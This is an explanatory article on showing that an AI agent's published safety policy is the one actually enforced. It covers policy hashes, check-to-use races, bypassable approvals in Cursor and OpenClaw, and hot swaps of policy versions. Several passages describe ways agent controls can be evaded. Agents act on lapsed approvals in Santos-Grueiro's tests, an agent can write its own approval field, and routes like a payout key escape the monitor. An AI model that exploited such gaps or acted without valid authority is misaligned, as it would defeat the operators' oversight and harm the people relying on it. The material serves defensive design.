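# Proving that the safety policy enforced is the one declared

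## What does a policy hash prove, and what does it leave open?

A machine-readable safety policy is a file of rules that software consults before a computer system acts. Companies have long used such files to control who may open a record or move money, and operators of AI agents (AI models that act through software tools) now use them to limit what the agents may do. An operator can publish the policy, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that outsiders know which rules the operator has promised to apply. The fingerprint identifies the exact text of the policy but doesn't guarantee that the running system follows it. The system may load a different text, misread the right one, or let some actions through unchecked. Computer security has several partial remedies for these problems, most of them older than AI agents.

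Suppose a shop's AI agent handles complaints and issues refunds. The shop's policy file contains the rule "refunds over $500 need human approval", and the shop posts the file and its hash on its website. Rules like this are ordinary. *Set up two-party approvals*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains how to require approval for refunds above a chosen amount. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to sort agent actions into three tiers: those the agent takes alone, those it takes while an operator is kept informed, and those that need explicit human approval first.

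### Hash, commitment and signature

A hash function turns a file of practically any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, which the shop uses, accepts any input shorter than 2^64 bits and returns 256 bits. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the specification from the US standards agency NIST, calls the function secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that gives a chosen digest, or to find two different files that give the same digest. Changing $500 to $5,000 in the policy file almost certainly changes the digest, but so does adding a blank space, because the function processes the file's bytes without regard to their meaning.

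This makes the published hash a commitment. The shop cannot later pass off a laxer text as the original, because anyone who kept the hash can hash the new text and see the mismatch. The difficulty of finding two files with the same hash matters most if the shop is dishonest. If such pairs were easy to find, the shop could write a strict policy and a lax one that share a hash, publish that hash, and later produce whichever policy suited it.

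That trick is far beyond current attacks. SHA-256 processes each block of data in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a 39-step version that would take about as much computation as 2^98.7 runs of the function's core. Nobody has carried it out. Researchers have produced two files with the same hash only for versions with up to 36 steps.

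A commitment can also cover a secret text. The Ethereum proposal ERC-8354 defines a policy commitment as the hash of a ruleset that never appears on the public ledger. But a bare hash doesn't hide a short policy well. A customer who guessed the wording of the refund rule could hash it with every limit from $1 to $10,000 until one result matched the commitment. A commitment to a secret text therefore needs random data mixed in before hashing. The shop's policy is public, so it doesn't have this problem.

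A digital signature also shows who made the commitment. The shop signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. Browsers use the same technique to confirm that a website is authentic, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. In that work, an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, without affecting any system in production.

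*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) combines these pieces for AI agents. Each agent would publish a signed, machine-readable policy before joining a shared task, and a blockchain would hold the hash. The paper describes this declaration as a record of what the agent "intended to do", which is about as much as it can show. The hash and signature prove that the shop committed to this text, and a dated public ledger can prove when, but none of them proves that the shop ever installed the policy.

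### From the text to the action

Several pieces of software sit between the policy file and a refund. NIST's *Glossary* of access-control terms distinguishes the policy engine, which decides whether to grant or deny a request, from the enforcement point, which carries out the decision, and the information point, which supplies the facts. If the agent proposes a $620 refund, a gateway between the agent and the payment service acts as the enforcement point and holds the request. The policy engine reads the rule, checks the amount and whether a human has approved, and returns "allow" or "deny". The gateway then forwards the request or drops it.

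In many systems, the policy engine relies on other software for its facts. Open Policy Agent's *Introduction* describes a general-purpose open-source engine that receives them from the software requesting the decision. Such an engine can work correctly and still give the wrong answer, because it cannot detect a false amount in the request.

Whether the action waits for the check also depends on the set-up. OpenAI offers developers two ways to run a guardrail, a filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls. In blocking mode, the agent starts only after the guardrail has finished. In parallel mode, the two run together, which saves time but means the agent may do unwanted work. Only blocking mode is safe to treat as an enforcement point for refunds, since a payment made before the guardrail finishes is hard to take back.

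The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the shop, this includes the engine, the gateway, the operating system beneath them, the hardware, and the database that stores approvals. According to a note in *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the telecommunications standards body ATIS, correct enforcement depends on the correctness of the mechanisms, their protection against tampering, and the correct input of the parameters that the policy uses. The published hash does not establish any of these three conditions.

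### The claim and its five conditions

What the shop's customers, or a regulator, would like to know has an exact form. Let P be the text that matches the published hash, and let E be the declared engine, understood as a function that takes rules, an action and facts and returns a decision. For every action a that took effect at some time t, with s the true facts at t, the claim is:

E(P, a, s) = allow

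The running system computes something slightly different. Some program E′ reads some rules P′ and some facts s′, usually a little before t, and returns E′(P′, a, s′). The claim follows if the primed quantities agree with the declared ones wherever the decision depends on them, and if a decision preceded every action in the first place. That gives four conditions, and a fifth for anyone who does not want to take the operator's word:

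1. The rules that the engine loaded are P.
2. The rules and facts behind the decision still hold when the action takes effect; neither changed after the check.
3. The engine reads P as declared, so that it returns the same answer as E.
4. No action takes effect without passing the check.
5. Someone other than the operator can verify the first four.

The first four conditions are sufficient for the claim but not necessary. A shop that mistakenly loads a limit of $300 breaks the first condition, yet P would also have allowed every refund the shop pays without approval. The claim concerns only actions that took effect, so a system that wrongly refuses refunds does not violate it either. The claim also assumes that E always gives the same answer to the same question. A language model that samples its verdict at random does not, so an operator who uses one as the engine has to declare what counts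 as its answer.

Each condition can fail at the refund desk while the hash on the website still matches.

The loaded rules may not be P. An engineer might raise the limit to $5,000 for a holiday sale by editing the file on the server, leaving the public copy unchanged. Something similar happened to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had for a similar incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process. xAI responded by promising tighter review and by publishing its prompts. This gives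 outsiders a P, but they still cannot see the prompt on the server to compare it with.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that when an agent starts a task, the policy engine hash the agent's running definition and compare the result with the hash on record. This check would catch an edit like the engineer's if the shop's agent definition included the policy file and the edit came before the task began.

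Facts and rules can also change after the check. Suppose a manager approves a $900 refund, the engine returns "allow", and the payment joins a queue. Ten minutes later the manager notices a fraud warning and withdraws the approval, but the payment still goes out. Security engineers call this interval the check-to-use gap. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes narrowing it by looking up the current policy and state again at commitment, and aborting if a change would alter the checks that the action requires. The condition also fails if the facts were wrong from the start. If the agent itself fills in the field "approved by", the engine is relying on the agent's own claim that the refund was approved. The documentation for Cedar, an open-source policy language, gives another example, in which an employee named Alice leaves and a new Alice inherits her username, along with any permissions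 that still refer to it. The shop's approver list could go wrong in the same way even if P stayed exactly the same.

The third possibility is that the engine misreads the policy. If it compares amounts as text instead of as numbers, "1000" comes before "500" because 1 comes before 5, so the engine concludes that a $1,000 refund is below the limit. The refund then goes out without approval, even though the policy file and the facts are correct. If the engine is a language model, a customer might get the same result by writing that the manager has already agreed.

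An action may also take a route with no check on it. Security engineers call the absence of such routes complete mediation. For example, the shop's gateway may inspect every call to the refund tool while the agent also holds a key that lets it send money as a payout. Stripe's approval rules can cover payouts, outbound payments and some other transfers only when the request comes from a key tagged as belonging to an agent. An agent using an ordinary key would therefore escape the payout rule, however carefully the shop wrote it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and places the monitor outside it. That is the right starting point, but the monitor must also cover every route the agent could use to move money.

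Finally, all four conditions may hold without anyone outside the shop being able to tell. A customer who downloads the policy and checks its hash has verified only the document. To check more than that, an outsider needs decision records, which are signed log entries that tie each action to the policy version, the facts and the decision. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes how a third party could check the signatures on the recorded facts, run the policy again and confirm the result. Each log entry also commits to earlier ones, so later alterations can be detected. This works well for refunds in the log, but it can't check a refund that was never logged.

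Rhodes and Kang (2026) make this division explicit in *Proof of Execution*. They prove that if an execution passes their checks and still violates one of the guarantees, then someone has forged a signature or found a hash collision, or the deployment has failed in one of three ways: an action went unrecorded, a decision depended on an undeclared input, or the recording clock ran out of order. Stronger cryptography makes forgeries and collisions less likely, but the probability of the three deployment failures depends instead on how the operator manages credentials, instruments the software and keeps time. To guard against unrecorded actions, Rhodes and Kang suggest that a single component hold all the credentials needed to change anything. For the shop, that would mean taking the payout key away from the agent.

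### Enforcing a bad rule correctly

A shop can satisfy all five conditions and still lose a lot of money. If the agent pays one customer ten refunds of $400, it breaks no rule. If managers approve every request without reading it, the approvals are still true facts in s. For the same reason, evidence that a guardrail ran does not show that the system is safe.

The mistake can also be in the policy file itself. In Cedar, a "forbid" rule that applies overrides every "permit" rule, but the engine ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose the shop writes one rule that permits refunds and another that forbids refunds over $500 without approval, but misspells the amount field in the second. The forbid rule then causes an error on every request, the engine ignores it, and a $50,000 refund goes through. The engine has still enforced the policy correctly, because P is the file, not what the shop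 meant to write, and E(P, a, s) is "allow". According to Cedar's documentation, its developers are responsible for evaluating policies correctly, and users are responsible for writing policies that say what they want. Cedar's validator would catch the misspelling if the shop had also supplied a description of its data.

### Honest and deceptive operators

How much evidence the claim needs depends on who has to be convinced and what they suspect. An honest shop checking for its own mistakes can get good evidence from a nightly job that hashes the file on the server and compares the result with the published hash. A test refund of $501 also provides good evidence, as does a search of the payment account for large refunds with no approval on record. The shop controls all of these tools, but that is fine because it has no reason to fool itself.

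A deceptive operator can fake every one of them. It can run the declared policy on a demonstration server and a laxer one on the server that handles customers. It can also write false decision records that describe compliant refunds and sign them with its real key. The signatures will verify, because a signature shows who signed a statement, not whether the statement is true. Evidence against such an operator has to come from something it does not control. It could come from hardware that signs a report of the software it loaded, using a key the operator cannot extract, which is how measured boot and remote attestation work. It could also come from a counterparty's records. For example, an auditor can compare the payment company's list of refunds with the shop's decision records and find refunds that have no decision record.

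Many real cases fall between the two. By xAI's account of the Grok incident, the company was honest and the person who edited the prompt was not. Tighter internal review is a sensible response, but outsiders had only the company's statement and could not independently tell whether management knew about the edit.

The same question applies to verification proposals, which often rely on trust in the operator without discussing it much. Rhodes and Kang assume that the gateway's and recorder's keys stay uncompromised, and their guarantees don't cover a full compromise of the recorder. If the shop holds both keys, their scheme can protect the shop from its agent, but customers still have to trust the shop.

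## How can something change between the check and the action?

Even an honest shop with the right policy loaded can pay a refund that the policy forbids if something changes between the policy engine's approval and the payment. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) bug. Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents did, and most of the remedies now proposed for agents come from there.

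### The Unix file race

Some Unix programs have more privileges than the people who use them. A printing program, for example, may be able to read every file on the machine, so it has to check a student's permission before printing a file for them. It first makes the system call `access`, which reports whether the student may read the file with a given name, and then the system call `open`, which opens whatever file has that name.

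*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw to the file name, which is "not a stable reference to a specific file object". Between the two calls, the student can make the name point to a different file, such as one holding other people's passwords. The printing program then opens that file with its own privileges. Both calls work correctly, but the program wrongly assumes that the name still refers to the same file.

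The usual fix is for the program to use the file's name only once, to open the file, and do everything else through the handle it receives. The handle keeps pointing to the same file whatever happens to the name, but the file's contents can still change.

### A monitor that reads its own copy

Programs ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, for services through system calls. A system call wrapper intercepts these calls and checks them against a policy. Robert Watson showed in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that attackers could often get around these wrappers, even though the wrappers run inside the kernel and see every call.

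A program passes small values, such as numbers, directly to the kernel, and the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. Longer values, such as file paths and network addresses, stay in the program's own memory, and the program passes only their location. The wrapper copies the value from that location and checks it. The kernel then makes its own copy and acts on that. If another part of the program changes the value between the two copies, the wrapper approves one path and the kernel opens another.

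Watson bypassed protections in all three wrapper systems he attacked. One of them, GSWTK, came with 23 wrappers that could run on Unix, and 16 of these had at least one such vulnerability. The sound wrappers he describes relied on values the program could not swap, such as the system call number or the kernel's own record of the program's privileges.

The same race can falsify a log. Watson attacked a test version of Sudo, a tool that lets authorized users run commands with another user's rights, and made its log show commands other than the ones that ran. A decision record has the same weakness if the monitor writes the record from its own copy of the request.

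The gap in GSWTK often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, which is under five microseconds on Watson's machine. In Systrace, another of the three, it lasted more than 100,000 cycles. The attacks succeeded every time on both despite this difference.

### Three cures and their costs

Suppose the engine checks request a₁ against facts s₁, and the system later carries out request a₂ when the facts are s₂. The engine has established that E(P, a₁, s₁) = allow, but the shop's claim is true only if E(P, a₂, s₂) = allow. P can also change in the meantime, which the next section covers. The shop can make sure that a₂ is the same as a₁, leave no time for anything to change, or repeat the check just before the action.

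**The wrapper can check the same copy of a value that the kernel will use.** If that copy is protected, the two cannot see different values. Watson describes a system that kept a copy of every such value in kernel memory, which made it significantly slower. Another approach made the program's memory read-only during the call, but this can crash legitimate programs that keep other data on the same memory page, and Watson found flaws in one implementation. Neither approach helps if the value is a file name and someone changes what the name points to.

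**One defense is to make the check and the action a single indivisible step.** A kernel can do this by locking the object, checking it, acting on it and only then releasing the lock. Several operating systems adopted security frameworks that place checks inside the kernel's code, next to the operations they control. This approach requires developers to change the operating system itself, which wrappers were meant to avoid.

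In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) measured the benefits and overhead of making the check and the action one indivisible step when many agents share a budget. Suppose a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each propose to spend 1 more. Both checks read the total as 9 and return "allow", so the team spends 11. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. When the Cedar policy engine checked each transfer and the database carried it out afterwards, about 81 went through. Cedar evaluated its rules correctly, but on totals that were already out of date. Every version that joined the check to the transfer let through exactly 50.

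The simplest such version uses one lock for the whole system, so transfers run one at a time. With 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, it handled about 53 transfers a second, compared with 86 for a version that locked only the budget involved. When the transfers involved almost no work, the single lock was slightly faster.

Locks work badly when a person has to approve the action, because a manager may take an hour to decide. Peng and Wu had one transfer wait for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one that drew on the same budget arrived. A single lock held throughout the wait blocked all of them. Releasing the lock and checking again after approval let the unrelated transfers through, but the competing transfer spent the money first, so the system refused the one the manager had approved. Reserving the amount while the manager decided avoided both problems, and the system turned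 the competing transfer away. However, the software that keeps the budget has to support reservations, and keeping track of them slows it down.

**Checking again when the action takes effect** is often the easiest fix to add, because the system that carries out the action can stay as it is. But unless the second check and the action form one step, a smaller gap remains between them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with one service that held approvals and another that held support tickets. A second check just before the update stopped every update whose approval had already lapsed, but none whose approval lapsed right after the check.

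A stricter design stopped both. In it, the approval service issues a single-use permit that expires quickly, and the ticket service uses up the permit in the same database transaction as the update. The whole procedure took roughly 50 milliseconds. But a permit stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. Also, when 16 workers tried to update the same ticket at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first update had changed the ticket that their permits described.

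### AI agents make the gap longer

A language model may take several seconds to decide how to act on something it has read, which is about a million times longer than the gap in GSWTK. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark to study the effect. They used 66 tasks from an existing test suite with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office accounts, all of which need at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks contain a possible vulnerability, meaning that an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed.

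They tried three defences on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring compares the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs, which GPT-4o compiled from the tool descriptions, and halts the agent before it completes such a pair. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and only 14% in the agent's own plans.
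- Tool fusing replaces a risky pair with a single tool that does both jobs without going back to the model in between. In the messaging tasks, it cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of tool calls that the agent actually ran) containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight to about five, too few to say much about how well the defences would work elsewhere. The paper doesn't explain why so few executed trajectories were vulnerable when most of the plans were. Tool fusing gave the clearest benefit. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tools atomic, but about 0.08 seconds still passed between the two calls in the combined test, and another program could change the data in that time. Fusing removes the model's thinking time from the gap,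 so it works more like a second check made just before the action than like an indivisible step.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and put only two in the category for this problem, *Mind the Gap* and the study by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In one test, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks at it and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents went ahead with the purchase.

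Three of the ten agents withstood tests in which a pop-up or an advertisement moved under the agent's click. These agents choose a button by its identity in the page's code, not by its position on the screen, so a pop-up in the same place doesn't receive the click. This doesn't help with the plane ticket, where the button stays the same and the price changes.

Jiang and colleagues then built a defence that records changes to the page while the model computes its next action, and cancels the action if there are any. They added it to one agent and ran 14 test cases ten times each. The fault occurred in every case without the defence and in none with it. A warning about page changes in the prompt made no measurable difference. However, an agent that stops whenever the page changes would pass these tests even if it rarely finished a job. Harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can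 also stop the agent.

About 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. Jiang and colleagues tried to exploit this gap with timed page changes, and succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with a random one. Watson had succeeded every time with gaps thousands of times shorter. The results differ because of how much the attacker knows and controls. Watson's program ran on the same machine as the monitor and could work out the timing or stretch the gap, whereas a web page cannot tell when a remote model will finish processing. A shorter gap therefore protects well against accidents and attackers who have to guess, but poorly against code running on the same machine as the monitor.

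Newer models still act on approvals that have lapsed. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the task without valid authority in 30 of 36 runs when it was not notified that its authority had changed, and in none when it was. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25 runs without a notice and 1 with a notice. A notice cannot help, though, if the model loses its authority after sending its last request.

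### Approving a name or approving its content

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI model. A project can give the model extra tools through a configuration file, which lists each tool's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the user to approve each tool once. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this approval only to the tool's name. An attacker could get a harmless command approved and later replace it with a malicious one under the same name, which Cursor would run without asking again. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), adds that the attacker needed permission to edit the shared project or a way to write files on the victim's computer.

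The researchers reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version on July 29. Any change to the tool's entry, even an added space, now triggers a new request for approval. This applies the first cure to an approval, but harmless edits now interrupt the user too.

It isn't always obvious how much an approval has to cover. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands on its user's machines, tied approvals to the text of the command. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains that when a command ran a script, the approval didn't cover the script's contents, so someone could rewrite the script after the user had approved the command. The fix compares the script with a snapshot from the time of approval. GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026), published a day later, reports the same flaw for scripts run by programs that OpenClaw didn't recognize.

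The two older races also occurred in OpenClaw. In GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026), the approved working folder was a link that could point somewhere else by the time the command ran. In SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53822*, the approval check and the part that ran the command each built its own copy of the command, as Watson's wrappers and kernels had done. The fix freezes the checked copy and passes it on.

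An action can differ from what was approved even if nothing changes after the approval. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 flaws, since fixed, that allowed a mismatch between approval and action in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, 13 of them in OpenClaw. Something changed after the approval in only five. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did, for example because the screen left out part of the command.

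### A refund that changes after approval

Suppose the shop's policy also forbids refunds to accounts under fraud review. On Monday a manager approves a $620 refund due to be paid on Tuesday. The approval system hashes the request, including the order number, amount and receiving account, and stores the hash with the approval.

If the agent raises the amount to $920 overnight, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the payment. This works as long as the gateway hashes the same copy of the request that it sends to the payment company.

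Now suppose the order number, amount and receiving account in the request stay the same, but the fraud team opens a review of the customer's account on Monday night. This changes the facts s, but the hash depends only on the request a, so it still matches and the gateway pays a refund that the policy forbids. Adding the words "not under review" to the hashed text wouldn't help, because the stored text would still match itself on Tuesday. To catch the change, the gateway has to look up the account's current status.

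*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows this failure in working agent software. One session gets approval to write to a file, but a second session saves a newer version before the first session writes. The software rechecks the requester, the file name, the type of operation and the permissions, and all of them still match. It doesn't check whether the file has changed, so it overwrites the newer version.

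The shop could store a version number for the customer's account with each approval and compare it with the current number before paying. But if the number goes up with every edit, changing a phone number cancels a valid approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, changes to a field that nobody had read led to several refusals for every model. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar mistake in an early version of its own software, which refused valid actions because the system had recreated an approval record with the same meaning but a new identifier.

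The gateway also has to check that the facts it relies on come from the same approval. Suppose one manager approves the refund at version 7 of the account. The account then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the refund but later withdraws that second approval. If the gateway checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names version 8, the first manager's approval passes one check and the second manager's passes the other, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's design prevents this by requiring all the evidence to come from one approval. The problem has appeared only in cases constructed to show it.

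Ideally, the gateway would look up the account and pay the refund in one indivisible step, but it can't because the payment happens in another company's system. *Matoi* (2026) runs into the same limit in a trial with the code-hosting service GitHub. It can check the approval immediately before sending a request, but it cannot recall a request already sent. For outside services, Peng and Wu suggest reserving what the decision depends on, sending the request with an identifier that makes it safe to retry, and settling the reservation once the result is known, but they leave the design to future work. A reservation works for a budget, since the shop can set aside $620, but less well for a fraud check, because holding the account's status fixed would mean ignoring any update from the fraud team until the payment had gone through.

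Even an indivisible check reads only what someone has recorded. If the fraud team opens its review on Monday night but doesn't enter it in the database until Wednesday, every lookup on Tuesday will show an account in good standing. The shop can shorten this delay by having the team record each review before starting it, but no change to the gateway will shorten it.

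## What happens when the rules are replaced while the system runs?

Suppose the shop lowers its no-approval refund limit from $500 to $300 and publishes the new policy file with its hash. It wants its servers to start using the new limit without restarting, which engineers call a hot swap.

The claim E(P, a, s) = allow assumed a single policy P. When the policy can change, every action that takes effect at time t must satisfy E(Pₜ, a, s) = allow, where Pₜ is the policy the shop has declared to be in force at t. Suppose the engine approves a $400 refund at 11:59, but the payment goes out at 12:01, after a new policy has lowered the limit below $400. That refund makes the claim false unless the shop has also declared that requests already under way finish under the old rules.

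### The steps of a hot swap

The *Bundles* page of Open Policy Agent's documentation explains how a running engine replaces its rules. An organization packs its policies and data into an archive called a bundle and puts it on a web server. The engine fetches the bundle, verifies its signature, compiles the rules and activates them in place of the old version.

Each engine checks the web server for a new bundle at intervals (10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example). If the shop runs 40 engines, they check at different moments, so for a short time some apply the $300 limit and others the $500 limit. If one engine refuses an agent's $400 refund, the agent can try again and reach an engine that allows it.

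A signed bundle includes a list of its files with a hash for each. To verify the bundle, the engine checks the list's signature using a public key that the shop installed separately, then checks that the bundle contains exactly the listed files with matching hashes. If any check fails, the engine keeps its existing bundle and reports the failure. This is sensible if the existing rules are sound, but it leaves in place any flaw that the new bundle would have fixed.

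The shop has to turn on signature verification, because an engine without signing settings activates unsigned bundles without checking them. Open Policy Agent can also update data with a patch instead of a whole bundle, but it can't verify signatures on patches. A patch with an empty list of changes deletes all the data in the engine's memory. Losing the list of managers who may approve refunds would make every large refund fail, while losing the list of accounts under fraud review would let those accounts get their refunds.

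The engine compiles the rules into a form it can run. A syntax error stops the activation, but a limit of $3,000 typed instead of $300 still compiles.

On activation, the engine overwrites the old rules and enforces the new ones immediately. It can't withdraw decisions it has already returned, so the gateway may still hold an "allow" for the $400 refund. If the gateway caches decisions, it may reuse that one until the cache entry expires. It can prevent this by storing the policy revision with each cached decision and ignoring entries from any revision but the current one. If a shop ships rules and data in separate bundles, the engine may load them in either order, so new rules can briefly run on old data.

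The old version is retired only when no open request, cached decision or stored copy can bring it back. Open Policy Agent can save its latest bundle to disk and load that copy at start-up if it can't reach the web server. This keeps the system running through a network failure, but a machine that has been off for a month may start with month-old rules. Open Policy Agent doesn't save data patches, so a restart can undo those too.

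The shop can follow a swap through status reports. According to Open Policy Agent's *Status*, each engine reports its identifier, the revision it last activated, the times of its last download and activation, and any errors. The revision is a label that the shop writes into the bundle, and two different bundles can have the same label. Using the published policy hash as the label makes the reports easier to compare with the website. An engine that sends no reports doesn't show up, which is one way a server can stay on old rules for months.

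### An old policy with a valid signature

An attacker who controls the shop's web server but not its signing key can't sign a new policy, but can serve last year's bundle, which allowed refunds of up to $5,000 without approval. Its signature is genuine and every hash matches. Open Policy Agent ignores the signing time during verification, and none of its documented checks compares the incoming revision with the one in force, so the old bundle would apparently pass.

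*When AI Agents Commit* distinguishes evidence that a document is unchanged from evidence that it is still current. A hash or signature provides only the first. For the second, the engine needs information that advances over time, such as a version number that can only increase or an expiry date inside the signed file.

Open Policy Agent lets users write their own verification code, so the shop could refuse any bundle with a lower number than the last one activated. The engine would have to store that number across restarts, and a newly installed engine would have no earlier number to compare against. Version numbers also don't help if the attacker answers every request with "nothing new", which leaves the engine on its current rules indefinitely. An expiry date deals with both problems, but the shop then has to keep signing fresh copies, and if its signing service is down for too long, the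 engines have no valid policy.

Sometimes the shop itself wants the old rules back because the new ones are broken. If version numbers can only increase, it has to publish the old rules again under a higher number. This takes slightly longer than restoring a file, but it leaves a signed record that the return was deliberate.

### Two sound versions and an unchecked refund

Mixed versions can do worse than apply an old limit for a few seconds. Suppose every refund passes through a front desk service and then a payment service. Under the old policy, the front desk forwards everything and the payment service checks for approval. The new policy moves the check to the front desk, so that customers get their answer sooner, and the payment service pays whatever arrives. Either policy stops a $620 refund that nobody has approved. During the swap, though, the two services may run different versions:

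| Front desk | Payment service | Who checks the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Payment service |
| New | Old | Both |
| New | New | Front desk |
| Old | New | Nobody |

In the last case, each service correctly applies a policy that the shop published, and both services' decision records contain genuine policy hashes. An auditor can therefore find the fault only by comparing the two records for the same refund.

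The shop can avoid this case by updating the front desk first, waiting for requests from the old front desk to finish, and then updating the payment service. To go back to the old policy, it has to reverse the order.

Some policy changes are unsafe whichever service is updated first. Suppose the front desk checks online refunds and the payment service checks in-store refunds, and a new policy swaps these duties. Online refunds go unchecked if the front desk changes first, and in-store refunds go unchecked if the payment service does. The shop would need a temporary third policy under which both services check all refunds.

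### One version for each request

*Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) studies this problem in networks whose switches take their rules from a central program. In its example, one switch sorts traffic and sends it to several filters, and the network must block remote logins from guests while letting students through. The operator wants to move guests from the first filter to the second, which students have been using. If the sorting switch changes first, guests' logins pass through the second filter while it still allows everything. If the second filter changes first, it blocks the students. A safe order exists, but it takes four steps, including a wait for packets already on their way.

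Their general remedy, the two-phase update, doesn't depend on finding such an order. The operator first installs the new rules on the inner switches alongside the old ones, to apply only to packets carrying the new version number. The switches at the edge of the network then start stamping incoming packets with that number, so every switch applies the same version of the rules to a given packet. Changing all the switches at once would be less safe, because packets already in the network would be handled under the old rules at first and the new rules afterwards.

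Reitblatt and colleagues studied updates in which each packet is handled entirely by the old configuration or entirely by the new one. They proved that if a property of a single packet's path holds under both configurations, it holds for every packet throughout the update. The operator therefore needs to check only the two configurations. Without this guarantee, ten services that each run one of two versions can form 1,024 combinations.

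The shop can use the same method. The front desk stamps each refund request with a policy version, and the payment service keeps both versions and applies the one on the stamp. The agent must not be able to write the stamp, or it could choose which policy applies.

The guarantee covers rules about one request at a time, such as "no refund over $300 without approval", but not rules about totals, such as "no more than $10,000 in refunds a day". If each version keeps its own running total, the two together could pay out $20,000 on the day of the swap. Reitblatt and colleagues also describe a stronger guarantee that keeps a whole series of related packets on one version. But the shop's daily total includes requests from unrelated customers, so the versions would have to share a counter.

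Keeping two versions takes memory. In routing tests on simulated networks of 48 switches, the basic method needed room for 80% to 100% more rules on the worst-affected switch. Updating only the paths that changed reduced the increase to between 9% and 66%. A second copy of the shop's policy file would take almost no memory by comparison.

Waiting for old requests to finish is harder for the shop than for a network, because a refund may wait a day for a manager, whereas packets usually cross a network in well under a second. The shop has to keep the old version until the last request that uses it has finished, and Sukapuram and Barua (2015), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the basic two-phase method doesn't specify how to detect that moment. The shop could count the open requests for each version, or set a deadline after which unfinished requests start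 again under the new rules.

*Reverse Update*, by Mattos, Duarte and Pujolle, relaxes the requirement so that a packet in transit meets the same policy or a more recent one at each later switch. This is attractive when the old rules contain a security hole. But that condition alone wouldn't protect the shop, because a refund that goes from the old front desk to the new payment service also meets a more recent policy, and nobody checks it.

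### Old permissions and new content

Permissions change much more often than the rules that use them. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that decides who may open what in Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system holds more than two trillion permission entries, with copies in over 30 places around the world, so a nearby copy may be a few seconds out of date.

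Suppose Alice removes Bob's access to a document and then asks Charlie to add something confidential to it. A server with an old copy of the permissions could show Bob the new text. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Letting Bob see the old text for a few more seconds matters less, since he could already read it.

Zanzibar prevents this with a token that encodes a time. When Charlie saves the new text, the document service has Zanzibar check his access against the latest permissions, and Zanzibar returns the token with the result. The service stores the token and the text in one indivisible step. Whenever someone opens the document later, the service sends the token to Zanzibar, which checks access using permissions at least as recent as the encoded time. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so those permissions include the removal.

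This adds little delay because most content isn't new. Checks with tokens more than ten seconds old outnumber the rest by about a hundred to one, and the system can usually answer them from a nearby copy of the permissions. SpiceDB, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, has a similar token, according to its developer AuthZed.

Zanzibar also protects against mixed rules and stale caches. For each request it picks one point in time, and every server that helps answer the request uses the configuration from that time. It labels each cached answer with the time of the permissions it used, so that a server doesn't reuse an answer from a different snapshot. Rounding these times up to a multiple of one or ten seconds lets many requests share a cached answer.

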